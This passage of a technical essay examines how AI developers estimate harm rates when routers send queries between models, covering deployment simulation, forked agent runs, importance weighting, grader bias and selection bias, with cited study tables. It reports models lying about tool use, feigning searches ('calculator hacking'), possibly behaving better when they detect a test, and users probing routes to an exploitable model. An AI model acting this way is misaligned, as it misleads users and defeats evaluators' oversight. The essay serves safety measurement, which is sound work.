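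OpenAI calls its version of re-running queries "deployment simulation". Williams and colleagues took a random sample of user messages from real conversations and deleted everything after each message. A new model then wrote the next answer, and graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same graders measured how often it misbehaved in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

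The main test was on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The team fixed its forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
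| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

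The forecasts were best at predicting large changes. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test on hard prompts. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better.

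The direction of the errors also matters for a safety decision. Of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, the simulation underestimated eight, overestimated two and matched one. A company that treated these forecasts as upper limits would have been wrong most of the time.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues used the same-model check, having GPT-5.4 regenerate answers in its own conversations and comparing the results with its real answers. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and live use, rather than from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspected that the differences arose mainly because it had used different software to generate the answers, a problem it has since fixed.

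Models also rarely identified the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore do so less often in a re-run than in a traditional test.

The study covered only OpenAI's Thinking models and the conversations those models had received. Its forecasts predict how a new Thinking model will do on the kind of traffic the old one got, so they are closest to logged rates. To estimate the model's full-traffic rate, OpenAI would also have to regenerate answers to conversations that went to Instant. The same software could presumably do that, but the published results don't compare a default model with a fallback.

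Anthropic has used a related method on agents. Its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included a test of destructive behaviour that resampled transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent.

Researchers outside the laboratories can re-run public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection whose users agreed to publication in 2023 and 2024. According to Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for the six categories most connected with agents were about 37 times as large as for the others, so old chats are a poor substitute in those categories.

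Very rare harms can't be measured in either case. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. An evaluator can re-run more of the conversations that look dangerous and give them less weight afterwards, but a danger that never appeared in the old traffic will still be missing.

### When the next message depends on the last answer

A re-run replaces one answer and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged, so it can be used to estimate what D would write if it took over at a particular message. It doesn't show what would have happened if D had answered from the start, because the user would have seen different answers and might have written different messages.

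Re-running recorded messages through model D can undercount or overcount the harmful answers D would have given in real conversations. Suppose model F refuses a request and the user gives up. D would have answered the first message with harmless background, then supplied the missing steps when the user asked for them. The re-run includes only the first message, so it misses the harmful answer. Now suppose F refuses and the user rewords the request 20 times. D would have complied at once and the user would have stopped there, but re-running all 20 messages could count 20 harmful answers.

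Many conversations are long enough for an early choice of model to change the user's later questions. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *MultiTurnRoute* that 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. Their platform tests routers in two ways. In one, routers choose models for the same recorded messages. In the other, a simulated user responds to what the chosen model wrote, so the test can include this effect.

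OpenAI also uses simulated users in its safety tests to create extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Each model's answers then affect what the user says next. However, the measured harm rate also depends on how the simulated user behaves. If it stops after one refusal but real users try five times, a model that eventually complies will look safer than it is.

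Williams and colleagues simulated only the next answer in their main study. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. This is some evidence that the error is small for common kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chat. It is weaker evidence about people who build up to a harmful request, since they are a small part of the traffic and their next message depends heavily on the model's last answer.

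### Coding agents that switch models midway

In an agent, the problem arises even without a user. A coding agent chooses each command after reading the result of the last one, so a different command at step 10 can change everything it sees from step 11 onwards. Some evaluators still test routers by replaying a recorded run with another model's recorded output substituted at one step, and assuming that the rest would have stayed the same.

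*The Replay Gap* tested that assumption by forking live runs and having one model finish what another had started. It switched between Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-14B, in both directions. The agents tried to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with at most 50 steps each.

Each fork came 30% or 70% of the way through a recorded run. The software started a fresh copy of the environment, repeated every command up to that point, and gave the next model the same history. Only one of the 11,702 repeated commands returned a different result code. One branch then continued with the other model, and a control branch continued with the original one. The control shows how much a run changes for reasons unrelated to the switch.

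The first pair of results in the table is the average share of later actions that differed from the original run. The study calculated this as the fewest changes needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. The second pair is the share of the original run's remaining actions that came before the first difference. A replay would have scored the new model in a situation that actually occurred only up to that point.

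| Switch | Fork | Actions rewritten: switch | Actions rewritten: same model | Replay still valid: switch | Replay still valid: same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | Early | 94% | 67% | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | Late | 75% | 49% | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | Early | 90% | 23% | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | Late | 61% | 16% | 39% | 86% |

After a switch, between 61% and 94% of later actions changed, but the switch caused only part of this. Even without a switch, the small model often diverged from its own recorded runs, despite a setting meant to remove randomness. Divergence was between 25 and 66 percentage points higher with a switch than in the controls. The early switch from large to small gives the clearest result, because the large model came much closer to repeating its recorded runs.

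Early switches usually had an immediate effect. The first action differed in 74% of early switches to the large model and 77% of those to the small one, compared with 35% and 6% in the controls. After early switches, only 3% to 8% of the replayed states were still valid. Later switches changed less, partly because the new model started with work the first had finished.

Five branches ended with a different outcome from the original run, all after a model switch. Switching to the large model solved one bug only when the switch came at the early fork, and another when it came at either fork. Switching to the small model at either fork caused a previously successful run to fail. None of the 359 control branches changed its outcome.

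This is weak evidence that switching changes outcomes, because the five cases come from only three bugs. If a change were equally likely with or without a switch, all five would follow a switch about one time in 32. If each bug counts once, the chance is one in eight.

The study also tested a simple replay method, which used the new model's recorded attempt at the same bug to predict the result of switching to that model. The predictions matched the real outcomes 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. The method missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have made three errors instead of five.

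A safety evaluator can make the same mistake with rare harms. In the running example, a method that labelled every answer harmless would be right 99.8% of the time but miss all 1,895 harmful ones. Overall agreement with live results is therefore a poor test of a replay method, so the evaluator should check how many of the harmful cases the method finds.

*The Replay Gap* used one agent program, one benchmark and two small models, which solved at most 3% of the bugs in their original runs. The two models also ran in different compressed formats, which may explain some of the difference between the directions. The study didn't measure harm or show that replay would rank two routers in the wrong order. Stronger models might agree more often on the next step, but different commands would still lead to different results.

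Forking a run and letting the new model finish it is a form of re-running, and it avoids the error in replay. But it is harder outside a benchmark, where a task may depend on websites, databases or other people's files. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm the company wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A separate model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the imitator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

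The result is promising, but the team had improved the imitator over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, and another judge might detect different flaws. The original session is also less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path, which *The Replay Gap* suggests will be common after an early switch.

### Why weights explode over long runs

If a company can't re-run whole conversations, it could try to reweight the recorded ones. Suppose it wants to know what the harm rate would be if F answered every message, and the router has a 1% chance of sending each ordinary message to F. F answers all three messages of an ordinary conversation with probability 0.01³, so a recorded conversation in which it did gets a weight of one million.

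In a month with a million of these conversations, the company would expect F to handle one of them alone. The estimated harm rate would then be 100% if that conversation was harmful and zero if it was not.

The analyst can weight each answer using only the choices made up to that point, which gives weights of 100, 10,000 and one million for the three answers. This helps measure harm that happens early, but not harm that takes three messages to develop.

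Long agent runs produce even larger weights, even with a much more balanced router. If the router picks each of two models half the time at every step, the weight for a 50-step run by one model is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Clipping such weights would make the estimate depend almost entirely on the cap. A doubly robust estimator multiplies its corrections by the same weights, so it has the same problem unless its predictions are already very good.

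Sticky routing reduces the weights. If every message after a diversion automatically goes to F, only the first choice is random, and the three-message conversation gets a weight of 100. But the log then contains no conversations that return to D after a diversion, so it can't show how safe returning would be. A live experiment can avoid the large weights by choosing the model once for the whole conversation.

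### How people respond to the router

Even a perfect re-run uses messages that people wrote under the old system. Under a new router, someone who gets a weaker answer may reword the request, leave, or pick another model by hand. OpenAI made switching models easy when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because the safeguards also affected harmless users, ChatGPT and Codex offered to retry a prompt on a less capable model.

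Each retry leaves a record of the same prompt sent to two models, but users choose whether to retry, and those who do probably want an answer more than those who give up. The less capable model's harm rate on retried prompts therefore describes users who retry, not everyone whose request the safeguards blocked.

Rewording can noticeably change the system rate. Suppose the company in the running example designed its router using traffic from before it had one, and re-running those queries correctly predicted 1,895 harmful answers a month for that traffic. After the launch, people reword a tenth of the 18,000 diverted risky queries until D answers. At D's usual rate of 10%, those 1,800 extra answers include about 180 harmful ones, which raises the total to 2,075. The forecast is too low for the new traffic because the old queries didn't include this rewording.

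If people with risky requests move to another company's product, the system rate falls. This can make the figures look better than they should, because the harm may still occur where the first company can't count it. If harmless users leave because the router keeps diverting them, the rate rises without any additional harm.

After a launch, the company can measure some of these reactions by tracking how often users reword, switch or leave in the hour or day after a diversion. It could use those rates to judge how far to trust the next forecast. Williams and colleagues also recommend using recent conversations. In their data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation.

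People who want harmful help have the strongest reason to adapt. They can look for wordings that send a request to whichever model is easier to exploit, and share the ones that work. An average over past traffic can't bound the harm this could cause, because it weights each kind of request by how common it was before anyone was looking for the weak route. If a wording always reached D and always worked, 1,895 uses in a month would double the number of harmful answers, and a re-run of the previous month's million queries might not include it.

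## Grading errors that differ between models

Re-running fills in the answers missing from the log, but someone still has to judge whether each answer is harmful. The calculations so far assume the grader is always right. If the grader's mistakes depend on which model wrote the answer, a company can correct perfectly for routing and still rank its models in the wrong order.

Let h be a model's true harm rate. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. The measured harm rate is

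s · h + f · (1 − h)

Suppose the company has run both models on all one million queries. A cheap grader catches 90% of harmful answers from either model, but it also wrongly flags 0.3% of D's harmless answers and 0.6% of F's.

| | True harm rate | Harms caught | False alarms | Measured harm rate | Flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.298% | 0.268% | 0.299% | 0.57% | 47% |
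| F | 0.129% | 0.116% | 0.599% | 0.72% | 16% |

F now looks more harmful than D, although D is actually 2.3 times as harmful and the grader is right about more than 99% of each model's answers. The ranking reverses once F's false-alarm rate exceeds about 0.45%.

False alarms matter so much because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by hundreds to one. If the grader caught 70% of D's harmful answers instead of 90%, D's measured rate would fall by 0.06 percentage points. A change of just 0.06 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would shift the measured rate by about as much.

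Grading errors distort the comparison less when both models have the same error rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3% for each, the measured rates would be 0.57% for D and 0.42% for F. The ranking is still correct, but D looks only 1.4 times as harmful as F.

The size of the error also depends on which queries produce the false alarms. If false alarms are spread evenly over harmless answers, the measured harm rates on the diverted queries are 6.1% for D and 2.9% for F, so F still looks safer where the company uses it. If they all fall on risky queries, the rates are 15.5% and 21.7%, and the company might wrongly conclude that diversion causes harm. I expect the truth is closer to the second case, because a grader is unlikely to flag a pasta recipe as harmful.

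### How a careful answer can look harmful

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. D gives a short warning, while F names the gas, describes what it does to the lungs and lists the combinations to avoid. Both answers are harmless, but a grader that reacts to hazardous detail is more likely to flag F's.

Automated graders react to an answer's style. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote answers in different styles, which hardly changed how humans judged their safety. A storytelling style raised one grader's false-alarm rate by six percentage points and increased the share of unsafe answers that three others missed by 12 to 24 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 graders and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preference for one source over another by up to 98%. Combining several graders reduced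 the problem but did not remove it.

*SalamahBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared safety grades from three Arabic language models with human labels on 480 answers from each of three other models. The graders' accuracy varied substantially depending on which model wrote the answer.

Graders sometimes differ because they disagree about the safety rule. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six graders on the same answers to questions about subjects such as finance. Unlike the other five, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. If D gives financial advice and F declines to, the choice of grader could decide which model looks safer. The graders agreed more closely about violence.

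Error rates can be far higher than in the running example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen set of graders missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Jailbreak answers are unusually hard to grade, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference to cancel some of the error, but according to the paper, errors may differ between systems and therefore not cancel.

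Changing the grader often leaves models in the same order when their scores are far apart. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 wordings of the grader's instructions on six models. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, while those in the middle sometimes swapped. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), replacing the grader moved five models' scores by about one percentage point on average and reordered only models within 1.9 points of one another. But D and F differ by 0.17 points, so a one-point shift would be about six times the gap between them.

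Agreement between graders also doesn't rule out a bias they share. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations and found that model rankings stayed stable, but noted that this test can't rule out systematic bias. Extra false alarms on F's cautious style are systematic, so the test can't rule them out.

### Which answers get graded

A company can't pay people to read every answer. If its reviewers mainly see flagged conversations, an answer's chance of being labeled depends on which model the router chose, which adds a second selection effect on top of the router's.

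Suppose reviewers never make mistakes. They read all of F's answers, because a diversion counts as a flag, but read D's only when a user reports them. Users report 20% of D's harmful answers and 0.1% of its harmless ones. Reviewers then read 1,205 of D's answers, of which 234 (19.4%) are harmful. F's rate among reviewed answers is still its logged rate of 2.61%. D now looks seven times as harmful as F, even though F looked 22 times as harmful in the full log.

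Weighting can correct this if every answer had some known chance of review. Suppose reviewers also read a random 1% of D's unreported answers. They would find about nine harmful ones, and each counts 100 times. With the 234 reported cases, that recovers the 1,170 harmful answers in D's log. To estimate a full-traffic rate, the analyst then has to correct for routing as well, so each labelled answer gets the weight

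1 / (chance of the route × chance of a label, given that route)

The two corrections multiply, which makes the estimate noisier. If reviewers read a random tenth of F's answers, each ordinary query in that sample gets a weight of 1,000, and the standard error of F's full-traffic rate rises from 223 to about 706 per million, more than half the rate.

Landesberg and Narayan say this requires that, among answers with the same recorded information, the choice of which to label be unrelated to what the label would be. User reports can influence that choice if the company records them. Reviewers who skim a queue and open whatever looks bad break the condition, because nobody records why they chose those answers. And if D's unreported answers have no chance of review, no weighting of the reviewed answers can represent them. The simplest remedy is a random audit that selects answers regardless of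 routes, flags and reports.

### Correcting a cheap grader with an expert audit

Experts can also use an audit to measure the cheap grader's mistakes. They label a random sample of one model's answers, and the analyst calculates

corrected rate = average cheap grade + average of (expert label − cheap grade) in the audit

The first average uses every answer, and the second uses only the audited ones. For D, the expected correction is −0.269 percentage points, which lowers 0.567% to 0.298%. For F, it is −0.586 points, which lowers 0.715% to 0.129%.

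Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead use expert labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then solve the earlier formula for h:

h = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Either way, the company needs separate expert labels for each model. If it applies D's error rates to F, the formula gives F a harm rate of 0.46%, and F still looks worse than D.

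Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Correcting each model separately with PPI++, a refinement of the audit method, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but about three times the true gap.

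Fiedler suggests checking s − f for each model before trusting a shared correction, and treating a large difference between the models as a warning. When harms are rare, this check can miss important differences in grading errors. In the running example, s − f is 0.897 for D and 0.894 for F, so the check gives no warning. Evaluators of rare harms should compare the models' false-alarm rates directly.

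The audit also needs many labels because harms are rare. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, if 100 harmful answers were labeled, uncertainty about D's sensitivity would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the standard error of D's harm rate. Reducing the contribution from false alarms to 0.03 points would take labels on about 41,000 harmless answers.

The next table compares four ways to use 2,500 expert labels per model, assuming the cheap grader has scored so many answers that its average has almost no sampling error. The true gap between D and F is 0.169 points.

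| Method | Standard error for D | For F | For the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cheap grader and average the expert labels | 0.109 | 0.072 | 0.131 |
| Cheap average plus mean error, random audit | 0.115 | 0.156 | 0.194 |
| PPI++, which gives noisy cheap grades less weight | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.106 |
| Audit 500 flagged and 2,000 unflagged answers, then reweight | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.049 |

The plain correction is worse than ignoring the cheap grader, because the grader's false alarms outnumber the harmful answers. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) work out when audit-type methods are more precise than corrections for sensitivity and false alarms. In this example, though, choosing which answers to audit matters more than choosing the formula. Most of the uncertainty is about which flagged answers are harmful, and 2,500 random answers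 from D would include only about 14 flagged ones.

The last row looks better than it is. Experts checking 2,000 unflagged answers from either model would most likely find no missed harms. That result would still be compatible with misses in up to 0.15% of answers, which is nearly the whole gap between the models. Finding no missed harms in 10,000 unflagged answers would lower that limit to 0.03%.

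### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* applies the audit idea to graders that give scores instead of yes-or-no labels. It fits a curve that predicts the expert's score from the automated grader's score. The recommended version also uses the answer's length, because automated graders often favour long answers. The method then averages the predictions and adds the mean error from the labelled sample.

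Landesberg and Narayan ranked five ways of generating answers: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with changed instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to be unhelpful. The cheap grader was GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, served as the expert, so the study measured agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

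Correction improved the scores much more than the ranking. The raw cheap scores ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly, and the corrected scores 94.4%. But in 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value. After correction, about 95% of them did, and the typical error fell by 72%. With GPT-5 labels on 5% of about 5,000 prompts, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every prompt.

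To test whether a curve fitted on one model carries over to another, the analyst collects 50 to 200 expert labels on the new model's answers and checks whether the mean prediction error is zero. In the experiment, three of the four other versions passed, but the unhelpful version failed because its predicted scores were 0.31 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked last, so the analyst would report its rank but not its score. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o mini overrated its own work by 0.065, which is a reason not to use D or F as the grader.

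A test of that size would rarely catch the problem in the running example. A curve fitted on D's answers would treat 47% of F's flagged answers as harmful and put F's harm rate at 0.37%, almost three times its true value. But 200 random answers from F would include only one or two flagged ones. Detecting the error with 80% probability would take about 2,500 labels. The test is useful for quality scores, where every label is informative, but passing it is weak evidence about rare harms unless the audit deliberately includes many flagged answers.

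Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Lee and colleagues' on 9,999 pairs of answers, using each to estimate how often people preferred one answer to the other. Their method's typical error was 0.004, while Lee and colleagues' was 0.061. The comparison favoured their method because preferences split almost evenly and the labelled sample had the same split as the test data. When they changed the share of each outcome in the labelled sample, their own estimates changed by up to 0.14, while those from Lee and colleagues' method hardly changed.

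This weakness matters for safety because D and F have different harm rates. Even if the grader had the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate for both models, the curve from D would estimate F's harm rate at 0.23% instead of 0.129%. A correction based on those two rates would then give the correct figure. If the grader's error rates also differ between the models, both methods need labels from F.

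### Grading errors in routing data

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) measured how grading distorts the data that companies use to train routers. They ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 51,689 queries and used the second-largest to grade every answer. They also checked the answers to two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedQA (medicine), against the answer key. The table shows how many percentage points higher the grader's score was than the score from the key.

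| Model | MMLU | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| E2B (smallest) | −10.9 | −4.8 |
| E4B | −14.9 | −8.2 |
| 26B-A4B | −22.6 | +5.9 |
| 31B (largest) | −23.8 | +5.5 |

The grader underestimated the largest model's advantage over the smallest on MMLU (15.9 points instead of 28.9) and overestimated it on MedQA (50.7 instead of 40.4). Garg and Sagtani think the grader rewarded confident medical prose even when the chosen answer was wrong. Because the error changed direction between the two benchmarks, a single correction for each model would fail if the mix of topics changed.

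Some of the errors came from the test's setup. A length limit cut off 65% of the MMLU answers, and the grader often marked these down even when the model had found the right option. The answer key also had a selection problem, because the comparison dropped answers from which the software couldn't extract a letter. These made up 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU answers and 5.4% of the largest's. Counting them as wrong would widen the true gap between the two models from 28.9 points to about 31.

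These figures describe errors in grading correctness, so they are a poor guide to the size of errors in grading harm. Errors in grading harm probably also depend on both the model and the topic, and a length limit could distort a harm test too. A reply cut off after its warnings but before its instructions would look harmless, so the limit would favour models that write longer warnings. These errors would also be harder to notice, because harm has no answer key except in special cases, such as attack code that an evaluator can run safely.

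In *Meta-Router*, Zhang and colleagues treat preference labels, which record whether a person or model prefers one answer to another, as a biased measurement of quality. The bias is the expert's rating of the difference between two models minus the preference rating, and it can vary from query to query. They tested this on 5,000 health conversations, with GPT-5 mini producing both kinds of label. It used rubrics that physicians had contributed to for the "expert" labels and no rubric for the preference labels.

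Subtracting the average bias from every preference label helped the router about as little as mixing preference and expert labels without correction. Estimating the bias separately for different queries worked better, especially when only 100 expert labels were available. An average correction is enough to estimate one model's harm rate on the traffic the audit sampled, but not to decide which queries a router should divert.

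Their method also needs overlap between the two kinds of label. If experts grade only questions with clear answers and users rate the rest, nobody can estimate the bias on the rest from the data. A safety evaluator could easily have this problem if experts label weapons questions and ordinary users rate everything else.

Preference labels have another problem with harmful requests, one that mostly doesn't arise with health questions. Someone who asks for help with a crime will tend to prefer the model that gives it. This bias could be large enough to reverse the label on those requests. If so, a company that learned its correction from ordinary conversations would send the most dangerous requests to the model most willing to answer them.

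## Comparing a router with the best single model

To judge whether a router is worth having, an evaluator can compare it with the best single model the company could use instead. If every model has answered every test query and the grader makes no mistakes, this comparison avoids both the confounding of a live log and the bias of a test set built from past failures. But if the evaluator uses the same answers to pick the best single model and to score it, selection bias will tend to make that model look safer than it is.

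Suppose 44 models would each answer 10% of queries harmfully, and the evaluator tests them all on the same number of queries, 40. A typical model gives four harmful answers. If the outcomes are independent, the lowest count averages 0.54, so the "best" model appears to be harmful on about 1.4% of queries. In nearly half of such tests, at least one model gives no harmful answers. No router can be expected to do better than 10%, because the models don't differ, so a router would typically look about seven times as harmful as the best single model. If that model were tested on fresh queries, its expected rate would also be 10%.

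A larger test reduces the error slowly. With 400 queries, the best of the 44 models would still look harmful on only about 6.8% of them. With 40 queries and two models, the figure would be 7.3%. The effect is smaller when models tend to fail on the same queries, because chance then moves their measured rates in the same direction.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) estimates that chance inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points on 14 language-model benchmarks. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, with 500 software tasks and 173 entries, is 0.9 points, while the median new record in 2025 raised its top score by 0.8 points. Repeated selection has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that systems choosing among their own successive versions overstated their gains by 10.8 points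 with 16 test items and by 1.8 points with 256.

### The direction of the bias

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) proved in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that, in tests of routers, the highest measured accuracy of any single model is, on average, at least as high as the best model's true accuracy. The highest measured score can't be lower than the truly best model's measured score, which on average equals that model's true accuracy. By the same argument, the lowest measured harm rate is, on average, no higher than the least harmful model's true rate.

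Their proof concerns the gap in accuracy between the best single model and a perfect router, which returns a correct answer whenever any model gives one. The perfect router's measured accuracy is right on average, so overestimating the single model's accuracy makes the gap look too small. An ordinary confidence interval can still give false assurance, because it assumes the evaluator chose the comparison model before seeing the results.

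Shihab and colleagues corrected for this by computing a wider confidence interval for each model's accuracy and allowing for any of the models to be the true best. With eight models and 300 science questions, the measured gap was 9.7 points. The ordinary 95% interval ran from 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the corrected one from 1.6 to 18.1. In a smaller pilot with four models, the ordinary intervals excluded zero on all three tests, but the corrected ones excluded it on only one.

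Splitting the data is simpler. Choosing the comparison model on half of the pilot questions and measuring the gap on the other half gave an interval that excluded zero on all three tests. This is the router's gap to the chosen model, which may not be the true best, but it is the comparison a company needs if it has to commit to one model.

Choosing the best of several routers on the test data overstates the router's performance in the same way. The strongest router in the main study beat the best single model by 1.4 to 2.6 points, depending on the test. Shihab and colleagues also computed corrected intervals for eleven policies (the eight single models and three routers). They could not establish on any of the four tests that the best of the eleven beat the best single model.

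### When the test contains new kinds of request

The proof assumes that all test questions come from one population, but a safety router may have to handle requests unlike any the company has seen. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured how much the choice of comparison model matters in that case.

Their main data came from HELM Safety, a public collection of test results. They used 393 harmful requests in seven categories, each answered by 44 models, and counted an answer as harmful if either of two automated graders did. They divided the requests into five parts, trained a router on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated the parts. They did this once with the requests divided at random, so that the training data covered every category, and once with each category kept whole, so that the test categories were always new.

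The router was compared with two single models: the one with the lowest harm rate on the four training parts (the honest choice) and the one with the lowest harm rate on the test part itself (the hindsight choice). This comparison was repeated for random sets of two, three and five models, and for all 44 models.

With random splits, the hindsight choice's harm rate was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower than the honest choice's, depending on the number of models. With whole categories held out, it was 4.5 to 11.3 points lower. The table gives harm rates from a separate run with held-out categories.

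| Models available | Hindsight choice | Router | Honest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

With two models, the router is 3.6 points worse than the hindsight choice and 0.7 points better than the honest choice. An evaluator could therefore use the same router and the same answers to report either that routing fails or that it helps slightly. With all 44 models, even a perfect router could only tie with the hindsight choice, because at least one model gave no harmful answers on each part of the test set. Across the whole set, the lowest rate of harmful answers for any single model was 3.3%.

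With two, three or five models, holding out categories still added to the advantage when Bhatti and Vaddina used either grader alone, but the amount it added was less stable. With all 44 models, the hindsight advantage was 1.2 points under one grader and 9.2 under the other. Removing the 100 copyright requests reduced the amount that holding out categories added with two models from 4.1 points to about 1.1.

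The contrast was similar on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. With two, three or five models, the advantage was 0.3 to 0.4 points under random splits and about 2.7 points when whole groups of tasks were new. The next table shows all seven sets of safety results that met the rules Bhatti and Vaddina set in advance, each with two models available.

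| Test results | Models tested | Hindsight advantage, random split | Hindsight advantage, new categories or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, main set | 44 | 0.26 points | 4.54 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| HarmBench | 19 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| HELM Safety, XSTest requests | 44 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| HELM Safety, simple safety tests | 44 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
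| XSTest, human labels | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The increase passed Bhatti and Vaddina's planned statistical test on the first three sets. On HarmBench, it passed only a second test, which they added later. In the last three sets, some models gave no harmful answers, which leaves little room for a difference. The bias is therefore large in one set of seven, and they couldn't predict which one. They had expected an increase of at least two points on AIR-Bench and found about half a point.

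### Why a change in the queries enlarges the gap

The average hindsight advantage is the sum of two non-negative parts, luck and regret. Luck is the amount by which the hindsight choice's measured harm rate falls below the true rate of the safest model. Regret is the amount by which the honest choice is truly more harmful than the safest model on the new queries. Bhatti and Vaddina derived a limit for each:

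luck ≤ √(ln k / 2n)

regret ≤ √(ln k / 2m) + 2Δ

Here k is the number of models, n the number of test queries and m the number of training queries. Δ is the largest change in any model's true harm rate between the training and test queries. The formulas assume that queries are drawn independently, and they give upper bounds. For 44 models and 40 test queries, the upper bound on luck is 22 points. In the opening example, luck was 8.6 points.

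More data shrinks the square-root terms but leaves Δ unchanged. Suppose model A answers 5% of familiar requests harmfully but 20% of a new kind, while model B has rates of 10% and 8%. Model A looks safer on the training data, but in hindsight B is the better choice for the new requests. The 12-point gap between them on those requests would remain even if the evaluator had a million queries of each kind.

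The HELM results fit this explanation. With random splits and two models, the honest choice was wrong in about 6% of cases, and the average loss in those cases was four points. With new categories, it was wrong in 21% of cases, with an average loss of 20 points.

Unlike luck, regret reflects a real difference in safety, since B is the safer model for the new requests. But nobody could know that before seeing how both models answer them. A company that grades new kinds of request within days and then switches models could recover some of the loss, so the honest choice is too weak a comparison for such a company.

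### A router that mostly served one model

The router's small advantage over the honest choice came almost entirely from picking a different single model. For each request x, it gave model i the score

s = λ · p(i,x) + (1 − λ) · p̄(i)

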